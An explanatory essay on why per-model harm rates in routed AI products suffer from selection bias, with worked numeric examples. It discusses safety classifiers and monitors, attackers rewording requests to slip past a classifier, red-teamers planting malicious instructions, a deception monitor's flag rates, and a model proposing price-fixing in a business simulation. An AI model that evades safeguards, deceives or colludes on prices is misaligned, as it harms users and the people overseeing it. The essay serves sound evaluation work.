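# Why safety evaluations of routed multi-model systems suffer from selection bias

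## How a routed system picks the model that answers

Many AI products use several language models under a single name. When someone types a query into ChatGPT or Claude, software they don't see picks the model that replies. Such a product is a routed system, and its router is the rule or classifier that picks the model. (A classifier is a program, often a small model itself, that scores an input or sorts it into a category.) The default model answers unless the router diverts the query to a fallback model. Companies route queries to save money, since easy questions don't need an expensive model, or to get better answers. They also route for safety, to keep particular models from answering particular questions.

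Safety evaluators often summarize a model by its harm rate, the share of its answers that break a stated safety rule, as judged by a person or another model. The name GPT-5 covered both a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how each handled jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, the fast model avoided an unsafe answer 93.4% of the time and the reasoning model 99.5% of the time, so their harm rates were 6.6% and 0.5%.

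Both models faced the same prompts there, but in live use the router sends them different queries, so a harm rate from live traffic reflects the queries as well as the model. Statisticians call this selection bias. The process that sorts cases into groups is also related to the outcome, which makes a plain comparison of the groups misleading. The information the router uses to choose a model determines how the bias arises and whether anyone can correct it.

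### Choosing before any model answers

The simplest router computes a score from the query and uses it to pick a model before any model generates text. If s(x) is the score of query x and t is a cut-off, the router sends the query to the stronger model when s(x) ≥ t and to the cheaper one otherwise.

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a more elaborate form of routing. According to OpenAI, its router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, its need for tools, and explicit user requests such as "think hard". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from real use, including when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. None of these signals measures harm, but the router probably still sorted questions by risk, because dangerous questions, such as those about the chemistry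 of a nerve agent, tend to be hard.

Usage limits and the router's continuous training complicate any later analysis. Once a person reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model answered instead, so heavy users got answers from different models than light users did. Because training never stopped, the GPT-5 router's rules changed over time, and the same query could go to the fast model one month and to the reasoning model the next.

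A newer example is Auto Router, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released in public beta in 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and its success rate was ten points lower. Practitioners have questioned how reliable the "stakes" score is in a long agent session, where a model takes many steps on its own. The doubt seems fair, because the fortieth step of a risky job may look ordinary when a classifier scores it alone.

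### Escalating after a first answer

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and a check scores its answer. If the score is too low, a stronger model gets the same query. With three or more models, this repeats until an answer passes or no models remain, and the user sees only the last answer.

The routing decision here depends on the cheap model's answer as well as on the query. If the check detects bad answers better than chance, it will tend to deliver the cheap model's better answers to users and send the queries that model answered badly to the stronger model. An analyst who sees only the delivered answers cannot tell how often the cheap model went wrong, so the log must also keep the rejected ones.

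Anthropic's API, which developers use to send requests to Claude models from their own software, has something close to a cascade. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order until one accepts the request. Unlike a cascade, the API moves to the next model when a safety classifier declines the request, not when an answer is poor.

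The classifier can also interrupt the first model partway through its reply. If the reply is streamed, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the user reads one answer written by two models. The stream's opening event still names the model the developer requested, and a log with a single "model" field can't record both. If the reply is sent in one piece, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

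### Diverting queries that a safety classifier flags

The third design scores queries for danger or sensitivity instead of difficulty. Most queries stay with the default model, and the few that score above the cut-off go to a different one. Of the three designs, this one links the choice of model most closely to the chance of harm, because the router is designed to predict nearly the same thing the grader later measures.

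OpenAI began testing such a system in ChatGPT in September 2025, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant for such cases. The router decided message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

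In February 2026 OpenAI applied this kind of routing to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated, as a precaution, as having "High" cybersecurity capability on its scale of dangerous abilities. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI announced classifier-based monitors for suspicious activity and warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a suspected cyber request to GPT-5.3-Codex could be answered instead by GPT-5.2, an earlier model outside the High category.

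By contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error codes and temporary loss of API access for the company's current cyber models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The loss of access can be limited to a single user if the developer supplies an identifier for each user. Otherwise, it can affect the developer's whole organisation. An error leaves no answer to grade, and blocking a whole organisation removes harmless queries from the record along with the suspicious ones.

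Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is the fullest public example of a safety router. Anthropic released one underlying model as Mythos 5 for a small group of approved partners, with some safeguards lifted, and as Fable 5 for everyone else. Separate classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 handled requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, so they also caught harmless requests. It reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

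What happens to a flagged request depends on where it came from. In Claude's apps, automatic model switching is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice to the user, a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it, and a model picker that stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back manually. If they turn the feature off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they reword it or send it to a weaker model themselves. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

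On the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has turned on switching to a fallback model. Under the default setting for switching, Anthropic chooses the fallback model by the category of risk. For one category, requests that the model write out its internal reasoning, Anthropic recommends no fallback and the refusal stands. If the fallback model is busy, the API skips the attempt and returns the refusal, so whether a request gets an answer depends partly on traffic at that moment.

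For about an hour after a diversion, the API sends later requests in the same conversation that have fallback switched on directly to the fallback model, without running the requested model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and does not guarantee that it will always apply. It is meant to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again, but it also means that a harmless follow-up is recorded under the fallback model because of an earlier message. ChatGPT switches models message by message, so the same follow-up could return to the default model.

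### A more careful fallback or a weaker one

"Fallback" suggests a safer model, which is what ChatGPT's was intended to be. Turley said it would handle sensitive conversations "with extra care". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) instead calls the company's fallback "a less capable model", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive.

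Opus 4.8 does not appear to be better behaved than Fable 5, so the protection comes from limiting what a bad answer could accomplish. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment found a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected the same of Fable 5 because it shares Mythos 5's underlying model.

The harm rate counts violations without weighing their severity. Suppose Opus 4.8, the fallback model, agrees to write an attack program but produces one that does not run. A grader whose rule forbids attempts will mark the answer harmful, just as it would mark a working program from Fable 5. The fallback could therefore have the higher harm rate even if diverting requests to it reduced actual harm. A high harm rate would be more worrying if the company had chosen the fallback for being careful.

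### The arrangement in late 2026

Routing rules go out of date quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the biology classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. At that rate, Fable 5 now answers roughly 85 of every 100 biology queries that the old classifier would have diverted, mostly mild ones such as questions about lab results or symptoms. The fallback model still gets the dual-use queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so its harm rate on biology could rise as soon as the classifier changes, even if the model itself stays the same.

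The destination has also changed for some flagged requests. Those about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated its own apps and platform on August 6, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to follow, so two versions of the router were in use at once for a time.

Fallback now also applies to models below Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice, label and lasting switch for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the switches permitted on the API: Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is therefore a default model for people who select it and a fallback model for people who select Fable. Pooling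 its answers from both roles mixes two very different streams of queries.

Fable 5.2, from November 2026, again shares one underlying model with Mythos 5.2 and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The fallback targets above are for versions up to Fable 5.1, and extending them to 5.2 would be reasonable but still a guess.

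OpenAI's current arrangement is less clear. In 2025 the company planned to merge GPT-5's fast and reasoning models into one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* instead describes two models, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both. The two names don't show whether the user or a router chooses between the models, so the published account of the GPT-5 router is best read as a description of ChatGPT in August 2025.

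### What a log must record

To work out afterwards how the router affected each model's harm rate, an analyst needs a record of every routing decision as well as the answers. Six fields cover most of what is needed. The last column shows how far Anthropic's documented API response format would supply each field to an outside developer.

| Field | What it should hold | Available from a Claude API response? |
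|---|---|---|
| Query | The full input, including earlier turns, files and search results | Mostly; the developer already holds what the application sent |
| Routing score | The number the router computed and the cut-off; the probability of each model, if chance plays a part | No |
| Model chosen | Every model that ran, in order, and which one wrote which part of the reply | Yes |
| Reason | The category of risk, a carry-over from an earlier turn, a usage limit or the user's own choice | Partly; the category can be empty |
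| Router version | The exact classifier and settings in force at that moment | No |
| Outcome | The answer, refusal or error, and later the grader's label | Yes, except for the label |

The missing score and router version are serious gaps. Without the score, an outsider cannot tell whether a query barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. A developer can only guess the router version from the date, and the staggered August update shows how that guess can be wrong.

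Refusals by the classifier and by the model itself have the same stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, and the category identifies which classifier fired. A sticky turn has no handoff marker because no model declined that turn, so the developer has to infer the diversion from the list of attempts.

Software between the model and the evaluator can also hide which model answered. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user suspected that some runs were going to Opus. The reply confirmed that the editor still labelled such requests as Fable 5. An evaluator who copied the name from the screen would attribute Opus's answers to Fable 5. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, avoids this mistake by recording which model served each generation when fallback is switched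 on, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

Logs also expire. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability to be kept for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases. If its evaluators want to compare how Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answer a flagged query from early June, they generally have until early July to do so.

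## What a safety rate of a routed system can mean

Even with a complete log, an evaluator has to decide which number to compute. "The harm rate of Fable 5" could mean the share of harmful answers among all the answers the product's users received, among only those Fable 5 wrote, or among those Fable 5 would have written with no router in front of it. Each number suits a different decision, and the evaluator can't compute all of them from the log alone.

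### Potential outcomes

Let X be a query, meaning the full input, including earlier turns and files. For each model m in the product, let Y(m) be 1 if m would answer X harmfully and 0 otherwise. With a default model D and a fallback model F, every query has two values, Y(D) and Y(F). Statisticians call these potential outcomes because each describes what would happen if that model answered the query.

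The router then picks a model, M, and a grader labels M's answer. This label is the recorded outcome, Y, which equals Y(D) if the default model, D, answered and Y(F) if the fallback, F, did. The other value stays unknown. For example, if F gave a safe reply to a question about nerve agents, the log doesn't show what D would have written.

The outcomes of a routed system can be arranged in a table with a row for every query and a column for every model. An ordinary log fills one cell in each row, although a cascade that keeps its rejected answers fills more. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes causal inference as filling in the missing entries of such a table. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language models, with the query as the context,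 the choice of model as the treatment, and a safety measure as one possible outcome.

The propensity, p(m|X), is the probability that the router sends query X to model m. A router with a fixed cut-off and no randomness has propensities of only 0 and 1.

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer the same query harmfully on one run and safely on the next. Y(m) therefore stands for the outcome of a single run, and averages over queries also average over runs. When a classifier blocks a request and no model replies, the analyst can treat "no answer" as another option for M, with Y = 0 if the safety rule counts a refusal as harmless. Neither Y(D) nor Y(F) covers a streamed reply that D starts and F finishes, so M needs a separate option for it.

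Conversations with several turns complicate this definition, because the user might have sent a different second message if D had answered the first. When Y(m) is defined for each query, it takes the earlier turns as they actually happened, so it doesn't measure how the whole conversation would have gone with another model. To measure that, an analyst has to treat the conversation as the unit of analysis.

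### Five quantities

E[ ] is the average over all queries in live traffic during some period, and a vertical bar restricts the average to some of those queries. P(M=F) is the share of queries that F answered.

The system rate is E[Y], the share of all answers that were harmful under the router now in use.

The logged rate of model m is E[Y | M=m], the same share among only the answers that m wrote. The system rate is the average of the logged rates, weighted by how much traffic each model received:

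E[Y] = P(M=D) · E[Y | M=D] + P(M=F) · E[Y | M=F]

The full-traffic rate of model m is E[Y(m)]. As Frauen and colleagues put it for outcomes in general, this is the average that would result from routing every query to m. It also splits in two:

E[Y(m)] = P(M=m) · E[Y(m) | M=m] + P(M≠m) · E[Y(m) | M≠m]

The log gives the first term, which contains the logged rate, but has none of the outcomes in the second term. For a fallback model that answers 5% of queries, the log is missing the model's outcomes on the other 95%.

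The counterfactual rate is E[Σₘ q(m|X) Y(m)], where q(m|X) is the probability that some other router would send query X to model m, and Y(m) is model m's potential outcome on that query. If q always picks D, the sum reduces to Y(D), so a full-traffic rate is the counterfactual rate of a router that sends every query to D. A new router that only moves the cut-off slightly requires fewer unrecorded outcomes, because it agrees with the current router on most queries and the log already contains the outcomes for those. Outcomes are missing only for the queries it would send to a different model.

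The average effect of diversion on diverted queries is E[Y(D) − Y(F) | M=F]. For a single diverted query, the difference is 1 if diversion prevented a harmful answer, −1 if it caused one, and 0 if it made no difference. The log records only Y(F) for these queries.

In a system with two models, the effect of diversion also determines what would happen if the company switched the router off. The queries that D already answers add the same amount to E[Y(D)] as to E[Y], so they cancel, which leaves

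E[Y(D)] − E[Y] = P(M=F) · E[Y(D) − Y(F) | M=F]

The change in the harm rate is therefore the share of queries diverted times the effect of diversion on the harm rate for those queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions. If each session counted as one query, removing the classifiers could raise the harm rate by at most five percentage points on the same traffic. An increase of that size would still be large if the harm rate with the classifiers in place were a fraction of one percent.

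### The decision each quantity serves

| Quantity | Question | Decision | Does the log hold every outcome it needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System rate | How often does the product, as it runs now, answer harmfully? | Whether to keep the product running as it is | Yes |
| Logged rate | How often are the answers that m now writes harmful? | Where to send human reviewers; whether one model's stream has changed since last month | Yes |
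| Full-traffic rate | How often would m answer harmfully if it took every query? | Whether to replace the whole system with m, or sell m without the router | No |
| Counterfactual rate | How often would the system answer harmfully under a different router? | Whether to move the cut-off or retrain the classifier | No |
| Effect of diversion | How much harm does the switch to F prevent on the queries F receives? | Whether to keep the router | No |

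Suppose a company wants to replace its fallback model, F, with a new model, G. The company needs E[Y(G) | M=F], G's harm rate on the queries that now go to F. G's full-traffic rate would be the wrong measure because it would mostly describe G's behaviour on ordinary queries, which the router would never send to it. The log contains no answers from G, so someone has to run G on the queries that now go to F.

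When a model is sold without its router, the buyers' queries won't match those sent to the routed product. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, who presumably ask about software vulnerabilities far more often than the typical Fable 5 user does. The model's safety rate for these buyers has to be averaged over their own queries, so its rate over all of Fable 5's traffic is only a starting point.

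The same limit applies, to a lesser degree, to every counterfactual rate. The definitions hold the stream of queries fixed, but people change what they send in response to the router. Some users reword a request after the router diverts it, and more attackers may target a product once they hear that its classifier is gone.

### Why a random sample is enough for the system rate

Suppose an evaluator samples answers at random from a month of live traffic and grades each one correctly. Each grade is the Y that the system rate averages, whichever model wrote the answer, so the sample's harm rate is an unbiased estimate of E[Y]. The evaluator doesn't need to know the propensities, or even that a router exists.

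The remaining error is sampling error, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n) for a true rate r and n graded answers. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful answers, and the standard error will be about 0.03 percentage points, roughly a third of the rate. Evaluators may therefore prefer to grade extra answers from conversations that look risky. They then have to give those answers less weight, which they can do because they chose the sampling probabilities and know them exactly.

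The safety rate still depends on how answers are sampled and counted. Leaving blocked requests out of the denominator raises the rate. Counting each answer once gives heavy users more influence than counting each user once. A sample that spans a router update, such as the staggered update to Fable 5 in August 2026, averages over two systems.

Random sampling alone doesn't determine which rate an evaluator has measured. In early live tests of GPT-5's fast model, OpenAI graded a random sample of responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paid users. If everyone in the test group got the fast model for every message, those figures compare approximately full-traffic rates. If a router was already sending some conversations to the reasoning model, they describe the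 fast model's logged rate instead. In OpenAI's test on fixed prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. This roughly matches the live results, which suggests that routing did not distort the comparison much.

Grading more logged answers can't make it possible to estimate the full-traffic rate, the counterfactual rate or the effect of diversion from the log alone. Each of them averages over cells that the log leaves empty, and every new row has the same gap. To fill the gap from the log, for instance by reweighting, an analyst has to assume that among queries with the same recorded information X, the router's choice of model gives no further information about how either model would have answered.

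*Causal LLM Routing* (2025), a paper on training routers from logged data, adopts this assumption as standard. In its experiments, ignoring how the old router had assigned queries made counterfactual estimates inaccurate and routing substantially worse. Frauen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to satisfy the assumption. For a safety router, I expect the answer to depend mainly on whether the log contains all of the classifier's input.

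### Is the system rate the only one that matters?

There are good reasons to care only about the system rate. People use the product as a whole, and E[Y] counts every harmful answer they received. It requires no assumptions about answers that no model generated. The full-traffic rate of a fallback model describes an arrangement that the company may never intend to use, and a poor result could lead people to reject a system that works well. Evaluating a new router doesn't obviously require potential outcomes either, because the company can give it to a random group of users and compare the two system rates, each measured directly.

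That argument holds for judging the product as it runs today, but not for decisions about any other arrangement, because very different systems can have the same system rate. Suppose that in one product both models handle dangerous queries well. In another, D would answer every diverted query harmfully, but the router catches them all and F answers them safely. If the two products are otherwise alike, E[Y] is identical, and no amount of live sampling can distinguish them while both routers keep working.

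Routers change, sometimes within days. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its safety test report, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to describe a new version of the safeguard for requests to help develop frontier language models. The new version sends these requests to an Opus model. A system rate from the first two days would have applied to a router that was no longer in use. The company could measure the new router in a live trial, but only by exposing users to it first. This is acceptable when the possible harm is a rude reply, but when it is help with a weapon, a company would want an estimate before any user gets the new router.

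A router can also fail. If a classifier stops working and the software lets requests through, D receives the queries that used to go to F. The harm rate on those queries becomes E[Y(D) | M=F], and the old system rate contains no information about it. If the software blocks requests instead, the harm rate falls, but the blocked requests go unanswered.

Attackers can produce a similar result on purpose by rewording a request until the classifier misses it. Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Successful attempts could be too rare to noticeably change the system rate and still account for most of the serious harm. E[Y(D) | M=F] is a better but inexact guide to this risk, because a wording that fools the classifier may also change how D responds.

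Finally, companies offer the same models without the same routers. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning model through its API, so those developers could learn little from ChatGPT's system rate about what they were buying. Anthropic likewise offers Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Fable's system rate reflects answers that other models wrote on exactly the topics where the underlying model answers Mythos users.

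### What the laboratories publish

Most of the safety figures in the two companies' system cards come from prompts that each company chose or generated. A company can test every model on the same prompts, so that the router doesn't affect the comparison. But the resulting rate is an average over a test set instead of live traffic, so it approximates a full-traffic rate only as far as the prompts resemble real queries.

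The GPT-5 system card mainly reports separate results for the fast model and the reasoning model. Its tests of factual accuracy come closest to full-traffic rates, because OpenAI ran both models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The fast model gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gave 78% fewer than its predecessor, o3. OpenAI's "production benchmarks" for disallowed content also resemble real conversations, but the company deliberately made them harder than usual, so their failure rates are useful for comparing models but overestimate harm in live use.

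OpenAI also used an automated monitor to look for deception in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses, compared with 4.8% of o3's. After launch, ChatGPT's router decided which conversations reached the reasoning model. The 2.1% is a good estimate of that model's logged rate only if the test conversations resembled the ones the router sent to it.

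Some of OpenAI's testing covered the whole system. Testers tried to break the system's safeguards inside ChatGPT, and two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to plant malicious instructions in content that ChatGPT would read. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. Such testing is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't yield a harm rate because nobody counted the ordinary queries that went well.

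According to Section 1.4 of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic evaluates either Mythos 5, without safeguards, or Fable 5, with them, "depending on context", and notes the choice each time. This is reasonable, because measuring dangerous abilities requires testing the underlying model, while measuring what ordinary users experience requires testing the product. Readers still have to check which version a figure describes before comparing it with another. Outside testers faced the same decision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some sought a "pure" score for Fable 5, while the alternative was to let Opus 4.8 answer what the classifiers had flagged.

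A result reported under a routed system's name may describe only one of its models. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran Fable 5 in a simulated vending-machine business, where it was the only competitor to propose fixing prices. No request in that test triggered a fallback, so Anthropic notes that the results describe the underlying Mythos 5 model. Safety results also depend on the standing instructions given to the model. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the instructions in its own app. Developers who use the API write their own instructions, so Y(m) can differ between the app and the API even for the same model and user message.

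Anthropic's main alignment test for that release used about 2,900 sessions, in which another AI model probed the bare Mythos 5 for bad behaviour. A smaller test, with about 440 sessions per model, ran Fable 5 behind its classifiers with fallback switched on. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8, but requests fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts, compared with fewer than 5% of sessions in live use. Every session in this test was an attempt to elicit misuse, so the fallback model counts for at least ten times as much in its scores as it does in ordinary traffic. The scores are useful for showing how the whole system handles attempted misuse, but they don't estimate the system rate.

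By September 2026, Anthropic was examining how the fallback itself affected scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps the "depending on context" policy and adds a test of what it calls the full system, with about 720 sessions per model. Anthropic found that fallback made several scores slightly worse because the conversation sometimes continued with a less aligned model, though it added that this model was also less able to give real help with harmful tasks. The policy probably still applies to version 5.2, because earlier cards state it in their introductory section and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful differences in that section.

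The 5.1 result does not establish that diversion has a negative effect, because Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 without the cybersecurity classifiers but with the others active, and those could block a conversation instead of passing it to another model. The test therefore compared the fallback's answers with the underlying model's answers on cybersecurity, but on biology it could compare an answer from the fallback with a blocked conversation, which can't produce a harmful reply. To estimate E[Y(D) − Y(F) | M=F] on those prompts, Anthropic would have to turn off all classifiers on the underlying model and let it answer every request that Fable 5.1's classifiers diverted.

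## Why each model's logged harm rate misleads

The logged rate is the easiest per-model figure to obtain, because computing it takes only the recorded answers and a grader. But readers can easily mistake it for a measure of the model's safety. An invented system with round numbers shows how large that mistake can be.

In one month the system receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 20,000 are risky and 980,000 are ordinary. The default model, D, gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary queries and 10% of risky ones. The fallback model, F, is safer on both kinds, with rates of 0.05% and 4%. The router is meant to send risky queries to F. It sends 90% of them, along with 1% of the ordinary ones by mistake. Within each kind, its choice of which queries to send to F is effectively random.

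| | Ordinary queries | Risky queries | Total | Harmful answers | Harm rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 970,200 | 2,000 | 972,200 | 1,170 | 0.120% |
| F | 9,800 | 18,000 | 27,800 | 725 | 2.61% |
| Whole system | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,895 | 0.190% |

If each model had answered all one million queries, D would have produced 2,980 harmful answers (0.298%) and F 1,290 (0.129%). D is therefore 2.3 times as harmful as F on the full traffic, but these logged rates make F look about 22 times as harmful as D.

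Suppose the company trusts the logged rates and removes F. The 27,800 diverted queries go back to D, which answers about 1,810 of them harmfully, compared with 725 for F. The system's monthly total of harmful answers rises from 1,895 to 2,980. Diversion had been preventing about 1,085 harmful answers a month, or 3.9 for every 100 queries diverted.

A much worse classifier would still reverse the ranking. If the router sent F only 3.2% of risky queries and still 1% of ordinary ones, the two logged harm rates would be equal, at about 0.29%. If it sent F any more of the risky queries, F would look worse despite being the safer model.

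Each model's logged harm rate is confounded by the riskiness of the queries, which affects both which model answers and how likely the answer is to be harmful. Frauen and colleagues warn of the same problem in measuring quality. If a router assigns harder queries to a larger model, a plain comparison of logged outcomes can make the larger model look worse.

### Kidney stones and specialist hospitals

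The same reversal appears in a well-known 1986 British comparison of two ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), while a newer method that reaches the stone through a small puncture succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to all 700 patients swaps the overall figures, giving 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture method.

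Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Like open surgery, F does better on each kind of case but gets a much harder set of cases.

An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone whether to trust the combined table or the split one. For kidney stones the split table is right, because stone size was settled before treatment and influenced the doctors' choice. A query's riskiness is likewise settled before the router acts, so it makes sense to compare the models separately on risky and ordinary queries. Splitting the log by something the answer caused, such as whether the user complained, would be a mistake. If D's harmful answers cause complaints, comparing the models only on queries that led to complaints removes part of the difference the analyst wants to measure.

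Hospital death rates can mislead in the same way. A specialist hospital that receives the sickest patients from a whole region can have a higher death rate than the local hospitals that send them, even if every one of those patients has a better chance of surviving there. Closing the specialist hospital because of its raw death rate would be a mistake, and a company makes the same mistake when it drops its fallback model because of that model's logged harm rate.

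### How far the logged rate is off

Let r(m,X) be the chance that model m answers query X harmfully. Its average over all traffic, E[r(m,X)], is the full-traffic rate. The average propensity, E[p(m|X)], equals the model's share of traffic, P(M=m).

Assume for now that among queries with the same X, the router's choice is unrelated to how m's answer would turn out. Then the share of all queries that m both receives and answers harmfully is E[p(m|X) · r(m,X)]. Dividing by the model's share of traffic gives the logged rate:

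E[Y | M=m] = E[p(m|X) · r(m,X)] / P(M=m)

The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high on the same queries. The numerator above therefore equals P(M=m) · E[r(m,X)] + Cov(p(m|X), r(m,X)), and so

E[Y | M=m] = E[r(m,X)] + Cov(p(m|X), r(m,X)) / P(M=m)

A model's logged harm rate equals the harm rate it would have on all traffic, plus an error term. The error is zero if routing doesn't depend on anything that predicts harm, or if the model is equally likely to cause harm on every query.

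With only two kinds of query, the covariance is the product of the share of risky queries, the share of ordinary queries, the difference in propensity between the two kinds, and the difference in harm rate. For F this is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.90 − 0.01) × (0.04 − 0.0005), or about 0.00069. Dividing by F's traffic share of 0.0278 gives an error of 2.48 percentage points, so F's logged harm rate is 2.61% instead of 0.129%. For D the covariance is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.10 − 0.99) × (0.10 − 0.001), or about −0.00173. Dividing by D's traffic share of 0.9722 gives an error of −0.178 percentage points, so D's logged harm rate is 0.120% instead of 0.298%.

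The error in F's rate is 14 times the error in D's, even though D's covariance is two and a half times F's, because the covariance is divided by each model's traffic share. A fallback model that answers few queries therefore has the least reliable logged rate, and it is often the model whose rate people most want to check.

The two errors also have opposite signs if both models do worse on the same queries. In a two-model system, any query more likely to reach F is less likely to reach D, so a router that makes one model look too harmful must make the other look too safe. The gap between their logged harm rates is therefore off by the combined size of both errors.

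The assumption behind the formula fails for a cascade, where the router checks the first model's answer before delivering or escalating it. If D runs twice on the same query, the router can deliver a harmless answer from one run and escalate a harmful answer from the other. The formula therefore needs another term in the numerator, E[Cov(1{M=m}, Y(m) | X)], where 1{M=m} is 1 if m's answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise. For the cheap model, this term is negative if the check catches harmful answers better than chance, so its delivered answers make it look safer than it is, even among identical queries.

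### Weighting benchmark scores by traffic

An evaluator who knows about this problem might avoid logged rates altogether. Suppose the company tests both models on a benchmark that matches live traffic and correctly finds 0.298% for D and 0.129% for F. The evaluator then looks up the traffic shares and averages:

0.9722 × 0.298% + 0.0278 × 0.129% = 0.293%

Every input is right, but the system rate is 0.190%. The calculation overstates the product's harm by about half.

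This weighted average applies to a product that sends 2.78% of queries to F at random. Most of those queries would be ordinary ones, on which F's advantage over D is tiny. Random routing would prevent about 47 harmful answers a month, compared with 1,085 under the real router. The other 1,038 come from choosing which queries to send to F, an effect that averaging the benchmark scores leaves out.

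The covariance formula gives the size of the gap. Multiply each model's logged rate by its traffic share and add the results. The left side becomes the system rate, and the traffic shares cancel the denominators of the error terms:

E[Y] = Σₘ P(M=m) · E[r(m,X)] + Σₘ Cov(p(m|X), r(m,X))

In the example, the covariances add up to 0.069 − 0.173 = −0.104 percentage points, the unrounded difference between 0.293% and 0.190%. With two models, the sum also equals Cov(p(F|X), r(F,X) − r(D,X)), which is negative when the router sends F the queries where F has the biggest safety advantage over D, and positive when it does the opposite.

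Readers therefore cannot work out a product's harm rate from each model's published benchmark scores and share of traffic alone. They also need to know how the router sorts queries by risk.

### Routers that sort the other way

A router built to save money might not send risky queries to the safer model. In an example with the same queries and models, F is expensive, so the router reserves it for questions that look demanding. Many harmful requests are short and simply worded, so the router sends F half of the ordinary queries but only 10% of the risky ones.

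F now answers 492,000 queries and gives 325 harmful answers, for a logged rate of 0.066%. D answers 508,000 and gives 2,290 harmful answers, for a rate of 0.451%. The ranking is correct this time, but D looks about seven times as harmful as F when the true ratio is 2.3. Averaging the benchmark scores now underestimates the system's harm rate instead of overestimating it, giving a weighted average of 0.215% when the real rate is 0.262%.

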